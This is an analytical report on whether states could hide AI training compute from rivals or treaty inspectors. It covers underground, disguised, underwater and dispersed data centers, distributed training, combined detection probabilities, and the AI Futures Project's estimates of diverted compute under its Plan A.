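Chips emit no radiation, which matters less for finding a data center than for confirming a suspicion about it. An enrichment plant also releases almost nothing that a distant sensor can detect, and radiation played no part in the disclosure of the three plants. But radioactive traces can help inspectors once they are on site. In 2003 the IAEA took samples at a Tehran workshop that Iran had renovated and found particles of enriched uranium, which helped force Iran to admit that it had tested centrifuges there. An empty data center would retain no comparable trace of what its chips had computed.

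A large AI project's size makes it easier to observe. North Korean engineers told Hecker that their enrichment plant could produce 8,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year. At 50 to 100 kilowatt-hours per unit, its centrifuges would draw less than 0.1 MW, about as much as 100 H100e of compute. The largest AI sites draw around 10,000 times as much.

Data centers, however, are far more common than secret enrichment plants. Once analysts knew that Fordow was an enrichment plant, they knew that Iran had failed to declare it and why that mattered. China has more than 1,000 data centers, and discovering another would not show what it was used for. Three governments took years to establish the purpose of the tunnel at Fordow, and agencies would have to do the same for many buildings.

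They would also have less time. A delay of two or three years at Fordow did little harm because the plant was still unfinished. If a rival took 12 months to build an AI data center and others exposed it 19 months after construction began, as at Yongbyon, the rival would have seven months to use it. That is enough for two or three training runs of the length Unemployment Labs estimates.

The nuclear record probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it includes only plants that somebody eventually exposed. In 2018 American researchers identified a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, which had reportedly operated for more than a decade. If so, Kangson was already running when North Korea invited Hecker to see its "new" plant at Yongbyon.

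## Underground, disguised, underwater and dispersed sites

Western agencies could see the tunnels at Fordow but needed years to work out what they were for. Most of the data centers in earlier sections are easier to study because they stand in the open, with chillers and substations beside them. Koopmanschap and Barten assume in their size estimates that nobody is deliberately hiding the site. They think a state would find it difficult to hide a site as large as 100,000 H100e, but they cannot fully rule it out.

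A state has to buy its chips, power them, cool them and deal with breakdowns wherever it puts them. An unusual location weakens only some of the evidence this leaves. The table compares four kinds of site, each with about 100,000 H100e in total.

| Kind of site | Evidence that fades | Evidence that remains | Easiest to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | Buildings and most equipment | Excavated rock, vents, power supply | During construction |
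| Disguised as a factory | New construction, deliveries, staff | Cooling equipment, power use that does not match the factory's output | During operation |
| Underwater | Buildings, cooling equipment, most of the heat | Shipyards, cable ships, repair ships | During construction and maintenance |
| Dispersed | The size of each site | Chip purchases, links between large sites, more staff | During supply |

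### Underground sites

China has openly known data centers inside mountains. The internet company Tencent built one in hillside tunnels in Guizhou province and says it has room for 300,000 servers. Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer, has a smaller one nearby. Large numbers of servers can evidently run underground. A new tunnel entrance in Guizhou could therefore lead to a data center, but it could be an ordinary commercial one rather than a secret one.

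An underground site is easiest to notice while workers are digging it, because they have to put the rock somewhere. If 10,000 H100e fit in about 2,000 square meters, as Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, 100,000 H100e would need about 20,000. Building a hall of that size with a 6-meter ceiling would mean removing 120,000 cubic meters of rock, not counting space for cooling and power equipment. Satellites can show a heap that large, but digging about 1.5 kilometers of two-lane road tunnel would produce as much rock. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, methods for finding underground sites may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction.

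In 1998 American intelligence suspected that a large underground site at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, was meant for a secret reactor or a plant to extract plutonium. After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and found mostly empty tunnels that suited neither purpose.

Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex in southwest Beijing could hide a data center for a secret program to build human-level AI. He cites *Financial Times* reporting that the complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. This is speculation, since he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and he thinks the complex probably does serve as a hardened command center. He adds that a secret program would try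 to hide the evidence, but that reasoning would make every large excavation in China suspicious.

An underground site has to remove nearly all its heat with air or water, because the surrounding rock can absorb very little of it. A site that draws 150 MW for 100 days releases about 1.3 × 10^15 joules, enough to warm 30 million cubic meters of rock by 20°C. That is 250 times the volume of the hall, and in 100 days heat spreads only a few meters into solid rock. If air alone carried the heat and left 15°C warmer than it entered, more than 8,000 cubic meters would have to flow through the tunnels every second. Such a flow would need large vents, and a thermal camera might detect their warmth. Mines and subways also have vents, however, so this evidence is most useful at a site already under suspicion.

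The site would also need a power line or its own generators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes covert generation as possible, because reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. But a reactor releases about two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, so an on-site reactor would roughly triple the heat that has to leave the mountain.

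### Disguised industrial sites

A state that puts chips in an existing factory does not have to construct a building. xAI did this openly with Colossus 1, which it installed in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. There was no land clearing or steel frame for satellites to record, but the new equipment outside was still easy to see.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building is easier than hiding it underground or underwater. Trucks can deliver the equipment in ordinary shipments, and nobody would be surprised to see workers arriving. They think that finished disguised and underground sites may be easier to detect than finished underwater ones, but that the construction of disguised and underground sites is harder to notice. They made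 detailed calculations only for underwater sites, so this comparison is an informed judgment.

An existing factory is the best cover for electricity use, since it may already have power lines that can carry hundreds of megawatts. But a factory that uses that much power would also be expected to produce a matching amount of goods. At 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, an aluminum smelter that diverted 150 MW to computers would produce about 270 fewer tonnes of metal a day than its electricity use implied. It would also need about 530 fewer tonnes of alumina, the raw material. Its daily freight would therefore be about 800 tonnes lower than expected, or more than 30 large truckloads.

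To notice the discrepancy, an observer would need to know both how much electricity the factory used and how much freight it handled. Satellites can show trucks, trains and stockpiles, but they show only how much power the lines could carry, not how much the factory used. Without meter readings, the observer might conclude that the smelter was running below capacity because of weak demand.

Heat is harder to disguise because computers need chillers or cooling towers, which would look out of place at a smelter, where most heat escapes through roof vents above the furnaces. This evidence is weaker at a factory that already has a large cooling plant. There, an analyst would have to compare images from different dates to find cooling equipment added without an increase in production. Below about 10 MW, the cooling equipment looks ordinary in any case.

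### Underwater data centers

An underwater data center consists of sealed capsules on the seabed, connected to the shore by power and data cables. Seawater removes the heat, so the site does not need the chillers and cooling towers that analysts look for on land.

The underwater sites companies have built so far are tiny compared with a frontier data center. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran a capsule off Orkney, Scotland, that held 864 servers and no GPUs and used 240 kW. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander has capsules about 35 meters deep off Hainan. It also has a partly submerged site near Shanghai, which was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026 and has a planned capacity of 24 MW.

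Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100e underwater, and whether others would notice. They estimate that the cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW. They do not consider power an obstacle, because submarine cables already carry more than that. They assume 2 MW per capsule, which is more than any fully submerged capsule is confirmed to have used. At that size, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

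### Heat at the sea surface

The capsules would warm the water that flows past them. How much depends on the volume of water that shares the heat:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

Teague and colleagues start with a case that favors the observer. The cluster releases 200 MW and is only 100 meters wide, and the heat mixes through only 10 meters of water. Seawater takes about 4.0 × 10^6 joules per cubic meter to warm by 1°C. In a current of 0.17 meters per second, the rise would be:

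200 × 10^6 ÷ (4.0 × 10^6 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) = 0.3°C

Even in the steadier ocean basins, the surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C (one standard deviation), so a rise of this size would be hard to distinguish from that variation. The actual rise would usually be smaller, because coastal currents are usually faster than 0.17 meters per second and a real cluster would probably be wider. At 0.5 meters per second, the same formula gives 0.1°C.

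Calm water would warm much more. Teague and colleagues also consider a flow of only 0.005 meters per second, as in a lake. At that speed, 150 MW from a cluster 300 meters wide would warm the water by about 0.7°C if the heat mixed through a depth of 35 meters. In summer, when a warm surface layer limits mixing to about 10 meters, the rise would be 2.4°C. This weakens the part of Webster's speculation about Beijing where he suggests that a nearby lake could partly mask a data center's heat.

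Satellites can detect large releases of heat into the sea. Researchers have used them to track warm water up to 100 kilometers from a South Korean nuclear plant with a capacity of about 5,900 MW. But a plant that size releases more than 50 times as much heat as the underwater cluster would, and it discharges the warm water at one point on the surface.

Satellites might detect a rise somewhat smaller than the 0.3°C threshold, because neighboring patches of sea tend to warm and cool together and an analyst could compare one spot with the surrounding water in dozens of images. However, Landsat's pixels are about as wide as the smallest cluster in the calculation, and tides would move the warm water around. SatVu's images are much sharper, but its camera lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to measure sea-surface temperature accurately.

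### Underwater sound

The transformers in the capsules would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate the cluster's total sound level at 127 to 147 decibels, measured on the underwater scale at 1 meter. A hydrophone, or underwater microphone, could pick out the hum from shipping noise at about 75 decibels. In their simple model, sound in shallow water loses 15 decibels each time the distance grows tenfold, so the range would be:

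range in meters = 10^((source level − 75) ÷ 15)

This gives about 3 kilometers for the quietest estimate and 60 for the loudest. The model underestimates losses over long distances in shallow water, so Teague and colleagues consider 5 to 20 kilometers more realistic.

A country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from its coast, so the hydrophone would probably have to be inside the rival's waters. The US Navy's network for tracking submarines can detect very faint sounds from hundreds of kilometers away, but it relies on a deep layer of ocean that carries sound unusually well. Most of the sound from a site 35 meters deep near the coast would not reach that layer.

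A hydrophone that picked up the hum would not identify its source, because ships, pumping stations and offshore wind farms produce similar tones. A single wind turbine can reach about 156 decibels, more than the loudest estimate for the entire cluster. A small underwater robot with sonar could image the capsules, but an alert navy could detect the robot, so Teague and colleagues think an agreement would have to allow such surveys explicitly.

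### Shipyards, cable ships and repairs

An underwater site is much easier to notice before it starts running. Building the capsules requires shipyards that can make large pressure vessels. About 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the capsules. Satellite photos of these yards might show an unexplained series of steel cylinders.

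Laying the power cable requires a specialized ship. About 60 cable ships exist worldwide, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy cables that such a site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions. If one switched off its transmitter, radar satellites could still detect it, even through cloud.

This evidence is useful only if somebody is watching at the right time. A state could have laid the cable before monitoring began, or as part of an apparently commercial project. Commercial growth would also make the shipyard evidence less distinctive. Highlander plans to have 100 modules off Hainan, about as many as the hypothetical training cluster would need. If factories mass-produced modules, another 100 might attract little attention.

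Teague and colleagues consider maintenance the biggest obstacle to training a large model underwater. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Technicians often fix faults in such clusters by reconnecting a cable or cleaning dust off an optical fiber. If the chips were in a capsule on the seabed, a ship would first have to raise the capsule, and satellites could photograph the ship.

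The 419 interruptions probably overstate the need for ships. Meta reported that only three required significant manual intervention because software handled the rest, although technicians would still have had to replace broken parts eventually. Suppose nobody repaired anything during a 100-day run on 100,000 H100s. The cluster would lose about 5 percent of its chips if every interruption permanently disabled one chip, and about a third if every interruption disabled an eight-chip server. A state that accepted such losses might finish one run without sending a ship, so observers cannot count on seeing repairs in time.

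Teague and colleagues conclude that a 100,000 H100e underwater site is possible but unlikely. It would make sense only for a wealthy state that cared more about secrecy than cost or speed, and such a state could more easily hide a site on land.

### Why splitting a training run costs communication

A state could also divide the chips among many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) defines distributed training as training at distant sites under one coordinator, and decentralized training as a community effort without one. A state would use distributed training, as companies already do for models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5. But some of the best evidence about small sites comes from volunteers and startups that train models over the internet.

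Sites that train one model together have to exchange updates, and in conventional training they do so after every round. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that if DeepSeek's V3 were trained this way over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days. The training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

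Developers reduce the traffic by letting each site train for many rounds between exchanges and by compressing the updates. In an early test of one such method, DiLoCo, sites trained for up to 500 rounds between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites, because each trains for longer without the others' updates. Epoch AI cites results in which moving from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 64 sites would achieve only as much as a single cluster with 44 percent of their compute, and 10,000 sites only as much as one with about 17 percent.

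Newer results suggest that the loss can be smaller, at least for a few sites. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the chips into eight groups that did not wait for one another. Models with up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. The method also worked with a mix of older and newer chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google DeepMind post about the research, reports that the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198 in a simulation with eight data centers.

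### The largest demonstrations

The table lists some of the largest public demonstrations, which tested different things. Nvidia linked two data centers, while Covenant AI let anyone with suitable chips take part.

| Demonstration | Model size | Where the chips were |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion parameters | Up to 14 groups, with 112 H100s in total |
| Nvidia test (2025) | 340 billion parameters | Two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart |
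| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion parameters | Many contributors on the ordinary internet, each with at least eight B200s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (Google DeepMind, 2026) | 12 billion parameters | Four US regions, with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run of its kind so far, by its own account. The model performed about as well on several tests as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, despite training on about half as much text. But its training used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025.

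Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, mainly because small developers and volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. A state that already owns the chips does not have that problem, and its main limit is how much performance it would lose by spreading them across sites.

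Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates this loss for very small sites with ordinary internet connections. For a run of 10^25 operations, the hardware would cost about three times as much as a single cluster. A run ten times larger would need $3.8 billion of hardware, about 120 times as much as the smaller run. Small sites also lack the memory for a very large model, so they would use much of their compute to overtrain a smaller one. Rahman calculates that the larger run would produce a model no better than one from a well-designed central run of about 2 × 10^25 operations.

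That is about the amount of compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and about a twenty-fifth of its estimate for Grok 4. Rahman nevertheless concludes that dispersed training could match current frontier models, but his figure supports this only if better algorithms make up the difference. He also had to extrapolate to models as much as 300 times larger than those in existing experiments, so the true loss could be smaller or larger.

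### What remains visible when sites are dispersed

A state that splits a run among large sites loses much less performance, but each site is easy to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW run at 23 American sites, linked by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber-optic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building and equipping the data centers. Training across it would add at most five days to a 100-day run. But even the smallest site would draw 300 MW, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger.

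The links between large sites also leave evidence. Crews usually bury long-distance fiber along highways, and the operator has to buy the cable and the switches. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis inferred that Microsoft and OpenAI had learned to train across several data centers. He based this partly on Microsoft's contracts with fiber companies, which he put at more than $10 billion. A rival might not publish such contracts and could use cables already in the ground.

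Small sites do not need special cables. They can exchange less data than an ordinary household connection carries, so Rahman expects internet monitoring to be of little use against them. Even if investigators found one site, they might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger training run.

Chip purchases are better evidence, because dispersal increases the number of chips a state needs. If 64 sites achieved only 44 percent of the performance of a single cluster with the same number of chips, they would need about 227,000 H100e to match a single cluster of 100,000 H100e. Rahman therefore considers chip tracking one of the most effective countermeasures, along with whistleblower programs and ordinary intelligence work. More sites also require more people to install and repair equipment, and any of them might talk. But a registry of chip owners would need the rival's cooperation, and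 outsiders already struggle to count the chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China.

A state might not need to disperse its chips. If Unemployment Labs' estimates are right, it could train a model like some of China's leading ones in a single small building, without any loss from splitting the work across sites.

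## Estimates of how much compute could stay hidden

A single building with a few thousand chips could escape every method described so far. The total a state could hide is harder to estimate, because each additional building, shipment and employee gives observers another chance to notice.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that a site of up to 100,000 H100e could exist without observers finding it. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, estimated that China could secretly divert about 1.5 million H100e of the world's compute. The two estimates are compatible, since 1.5 million H100e could be split among 15 sites of 100,000 each.

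### How large a hidden site could be

For undisguised sites, Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100e, based on Clymer's classifier. They say observers cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if its owner is actively hiding it. They rate satellites, aircraft and electricity monitoring as partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000 H100e and ineffective against one of 10,000. These ratings are judgments. Koopmanschap and Barten did not test any method against a concealed site, and they say the effect of concealment is very uncertain.

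*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar figure. It says a state that already has the AI chips could probably hide each cluster of 5,000. A cluster of 5,000 B200s would have about 12,600 H100e and draw about 11 MW of IT power. The paper expects that a state could conceal the extra cooling, and notes that many existing data centers have enough power for such a cluster. It therefore recommends tracking chips instead of buildings.

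Chip production limits how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten put this limit at about a million chips, the number they expect to remain untraced after further research. But that number excludes chips with known owners, and a Chinese company could move chips it is known to own to a secret site. A limit for China would have to start from the country's total compute, which was 1.4 million to 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

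### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a course called Plan A, in which governments would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China would agree to slow AI development and jointly control the supply of new chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they would trace existing chips using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, then move nearly all of them to data centers that the other side can inspect.

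The project also modeled what would happen if China cheated by diverting chips, starting a year before the deal takes effect, so that it could leave them out of its declaration. A competent effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, according to a passage quoted in the comments on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post about further research. The estimate assumes that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently.

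The next step is to convert the share into chips:

hidden compute = world compute at the start of the deal × share diverted

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, more than four times the total estimated earlier for the end of 2026. The interval is therefore 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a median of 1.5 million, or about 0.75 percent of the total. The same percentage of today's compute would be only about 340,000 H100e.

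Once the deal begins, joint control of chip production is supposed to keep new chips from reaching the secret project. The project's compute stays roughly constant while legal compute grows. Inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies also have years to find it. The median of 1.5 million H100e does not account for this later detection. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the secret project has about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median.

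The model then estimates how quickly the secret project could advance. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes AI research progress six times slower during an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Its 80 percent interval for the slowdown is 3.5 to 8 times. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who is apparently one of the plan's authors says that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading developers had before the deal. If the rule for a tenfold cut also holds at larger gaps, then:

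slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ 30) = about 14

The secret project would take about 14 years, with a range of 6 to 22, to make the progress a leading developer would have made in one year. This is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's statement that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a dangerous AI.

The same commenter puts the chance that a secret project would surpass top human experts, undetected, before 2040 at around 10 percent, and the chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then at about 50 percent. By these estimates, cheating with hidden chips is a smaller risk to the plan than politics.

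All these numbers are rough. The project says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. Summaries of its work also differ. Astral Codex Ten says the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of chips, leaving 1.5 percent hidden, which is slightly above the top of the project's interval and twice its median.

The result also depends on the agreement working as designed. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware. He adds that, by the project's own account, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

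### The same question without an agreement

The AI Futures Project's estimate does not apply to a rival that has expelled inspectors or never admitted them. Without an agreement, the hidden share would probably be several times larger.

One reason is that the rival would not have to declare anything. Under Plan A, an undeclared data center is a violation in itself, so the United States only has to show that it exists. Without a deal, the United States would also have to show what the data center was for. The rival could also keep adding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments control all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. Without such control, they would have to keep searching. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output in 2025 alone at 530,000 H100e, and any of those chips could go to an undisclosed site.

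Current figures give a rough idea of the difference. China had about 1.78 million H100e at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is right. That was 8.8 percent of the world's total, so China could not have hidden more than this at home. Epoch AI has located 46 percent of compute worldwide. If observers had located the same share of China's, then:

1.78 million × 0.54 = 960,000 H100e not located

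This is 4.8 percent of the world's total, more than three times the upper end of the AI Futures Project's interval. The true figure could be higher, because Chinese companies publish less than American ones, or lower, because intelligence agencies may know about sites that Epoch AI does not. But the think tank IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally, which suggests it considers their present methods inadequate.

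Most of these 960,000 H100e are probably in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody has tried to hide. A state without treaty obligations has little reason to conceal a cloud company's servers. It has a stronger reason if it fears attack, since a rival cannot bomb or sabotage a site it has not found. In a crisis, the state could therefore start deliberately hiding chips that its rival has not yet located, without moving them.

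Two factors, however, reduce the threat from a hidden project. China has a much smaller share of the world's chips than the United States, and export controls may reduce it further. A hidden project would also be less decisive if other countries had not agreed to slow down. Under Plan A, a cheater has years to catch up because other developers are deliberately advancing slowly. Without the plan, it would compete against developers who add compute as fast as they can.

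### Combining several methods

No public estimate exists of the chance that an intelligence agency using every method at once would find a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten say this is hard to estimate from public information. A worked example can still show how each method's chance of detection combines with the others.

Suppose that a rival runs a hidden site of 100,000 H100e and that observers use five methods. The chances in the middle column are assumptions. If the methods are independent, the site stays hidden only if all five fail:

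chance of a miss = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.18

Together, the five methods would have an 82 percent chance of finding the site within a year, although none would have more than a 40 percent chance alone.

The methods are unlikely to be fully independent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity monitoring as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw a suspicious amount of power. But a site inside a mountain with its own reactor would evade both. If the site were also on a closed military base where its staff lived, and a state-owned factory supplied its chips directly, the other three methods might fail too.

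Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that precautions like these defeat all five methods. For each method's overall chance of success to stay the same, its chance in the other 70 percent of cases must be higher, as the right-hand column shows.

| Method | Chance of finding the site in a year | Chance if no shared failure occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 40 percent | 57 percent |
| Heat and electricity | 20 percent | 29 percent |
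| Chip records | 30 percent | 43 percent |
| Intercepts and intrusion | 30 percent | 43 percent |
| Human sources | 25 percent | 36 percent |
| At least one of the five | 82 percent | 94 percent |

The overall chance of detection is then 0.7 × 94 percent, or 66 percent. The chance of a miss has almost doubled, from 18 to 34 percent, even though each method's average chance of detection is the same as before.

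The difference grows over time. If the methods were independent and observers had a fresh chance every year, the probability of finding the site within three years would be 99.5 percent. With the shared failure, it would be 70 percent after three years and would never go higher. A sixth method would not help either, unless it worked against the precautions that defeated the other five. An agency would therefore gain more from a source with different weaknesses, such as one person inside the project, than from another satellite.

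### How the required confidence changes the answer

The chance of catching the site also depends on how much evidence a government requires before it acts. If the five methods detect the site independently of one another, a government that acts on any single alarm would catch it 82 percent of the time but would also act on many false alarms. A government that waits for a second method to confirm the alarm would catch it only 45 percent of the time.

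Finding nothing is evidence against a hidden site, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the detection methods share a cause of failure. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a site exists. After a year without any sign of it, that estimate should fall to about 4 percent if the methods are independent and 8 percent if they share a cause of failure. After many years, it would approach zero in the first case but would not fall below 7 percent in the second. If the methods share a cause of failure, the government therefore could not become 99 percent sure that no site exists by continuing the same search.

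The required confidence also affects how large a hidden project a government has to allow for. Take the clusters of 5,000 B200s described above, and suppose that each has the same independent chance of discovery in a year. The number of clusters that gives observers a chosen chance of finding at least one is:

number of clusters = ln(1 − required confidence) ÷ ln(1 − chance of finding each cluster)

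| Required confidence of finding at least one cluster | Project size if each has a 10 percent chance of discovery | Project size if each has a 2 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 88,000 H100e | 440,000 H100e |
| 90 percent | 277,000 H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
| 99 percent | 554,000 H100e | 2.9 million H100e |

If each cluster has a 10 percent chance of discovery, a government satisfied with even odds could say that a hidden project probably has less than 88,000 H100e. To be 99 percent confident, it would have to allow for more than six times as much. If the chance were only 2 percent, the same 99 percent confidence would mean allowing for 2.9 million H100e, more than China's entire compute at the end of 2025.

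Finding one cluster would expose the project but not most of its chips. With 44 clusters and a 10 percent chance of finding each in a year, observers would find four or five that year on average, leaving about 90 percent of the compute in place. One discovery may be enough to prove a treaty violation, but a state that plans to disable the project would need to find more of the clusters.

The AI Futures Project's median is the amount of compute that a Chinese effort would have an even chance of exceeding. Its interval covers 80 percent of cases, so there is still about a 10 percent chance that China could divert more than 1.4 percent of the world's compute. A government that wanted 90 percent confidence would have to plan for 2.8 million H100e instead of 1.5 million.

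### Hidden projects and the frontier runs of late 2026

Whether a hidden project is dangerous depends partly on how long it would need to train a leading model. Developers have not published how much compute the largest training runs of late 2026 used, so working out that time requires an estimate of the compute.

One way to estimate the compute used in a frontier training run at the end of 2026 is to extend the past trend. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI's more recent figure for frontier models is fivefold a year. A year and a half of growth at those rates gives 4 to 6 × 10^27 operations.

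Another estimate comes from the hardware. A site with a million H100e, roughly the size of Stargate Abilene, would perform 6.8 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 40 percent of its peak speed if it did nothing else. The two estimates are close, but both would be too low if a developer had trained a model across several large sites.

| Hidden compute | Facility power | Time to match a run of 5 × 10^27 operations | Time to match a run of 6.8 × 10^27 operations |
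|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100–150 MW | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 500,000 H100e | 500–750 MW | 146 days | 200 days |
| 1.5 million H100e | 1,500–2,250 MW | 49 days | 67 days |

With 100,000 H100e, a project would finish in late 2028 at the earliest, when its model would be two years out of date. With 500,000, it could match a frontier run in five to seven months. With 1.5 million, it would have more compute than Abilene and could train a frontier model faster than most developers.

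These times are optimistic for the hidden project. If experiments and failed runs took up two thirds of the chips, all the times would triple, and the smallest project would need at least six years. A state could not easily hide 1.5 million H100e in one place, and dividing the work among sites would reduce performance. If the largest project split its chips among 64 sites and achieved only 44 percent of a single cluster's performance, as in the earlier example, its main run would take 111 to 152 days, even if it used every chip.

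China would also need more electricity than the table shows if it used its own chips. At Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e, a project with 1.5 million H100e would need about 3,150 MW of IT power, more than 18 times as much as the three buildings operating there.

### Two trends that help a hidden project and one that hurts it

Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that could hold 10,000 H100e today could hold 41,000 in three years and about 105,000 in five. A building near the limit of what Clymer's classifier could detect would then have as much compute as a site that Koopmanschap and Barten now consider difficult to hide.

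Improvements in chip energy efficiency help a hidden project only if it can obtain new chips, since those already installed do not improve. Export controls therefore limit both how many chips a hidden site has and how much it benefits from these improvements. Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2, a gap equal to two years of progress at 1.6-fold a year.

Better algorithms help even a site with old chips, because they reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The AI Futures Project expects algorithms to spread to secret projects much more easily than chips do, especially if legal developers have to publish their research, as Plan A requires.

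If the largest training runs keep growing 4.1-fold a year, a hidden site with a fixed number of chips will matter less each year because it will fall further behind them. The table applies this growth rate to a hidden site of 100,000 H100e that never replaces its chips, starting from the estimate of 5 × 10^27 operations. It also assumes, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year.

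| Starting date of the run | Time to match that year's frontier run in compute | Time to match the ability of a late-2026 frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Late 2027 | 8 years | 8 months |
| Late 2028 | 34 years | 81 days |
| Late 2029 | 138 years | 27 days |

The hidden site soon becomes irrelevant to a race for the most capable model, but by late 2029 it could reproduce a late-2026 model in less than a month. If today's frontier models, or slightly better ones, can do serious harm, the site becomes more dangerous each year even as it falls behind.

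A large national effort would widen the gap much faster. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a US government project that consolidated private compute could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. A hidden site of 100,000 H100e would need 80 years for the same run, and a project with 1.5 million H100e would need more than five years.

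Frontier growth may also slow, because of a treaty or because developers run out of money or electricity. The times in the middle column would then stop rising while those in the right-hand column continued to fall. Plan A tries to avoid this by letting legal compute grow while limiting algorithmic progress, so that hidden chips become a shrinking share of the total. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a limit on compute would be easier to enforce. But it would also restrict legal projects' compute, so a fixed stock of hidden chips would remain a larger share of the world's compute than under Plan A.

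### Whether a small project would matter

Some researchers think any project large enough to compete would be too large to hide. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the case for Plan A, write that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. Spreading the chips across many small sites would not solve the problem, because those sites would need more chips in total to match a single cluster.

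*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports part of this view. It estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips of all speeds by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million for the United States. But it argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough compute for one developer to match American capabilities, not the national total. Concentrating compute also makes a project easier to see.

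Others doubt that a dangerous project needs so many chips. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites DeepSeek's success with less compute as a reminder that Chinese organizations may have other routes to advanced AI. It also says the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking China's progress.

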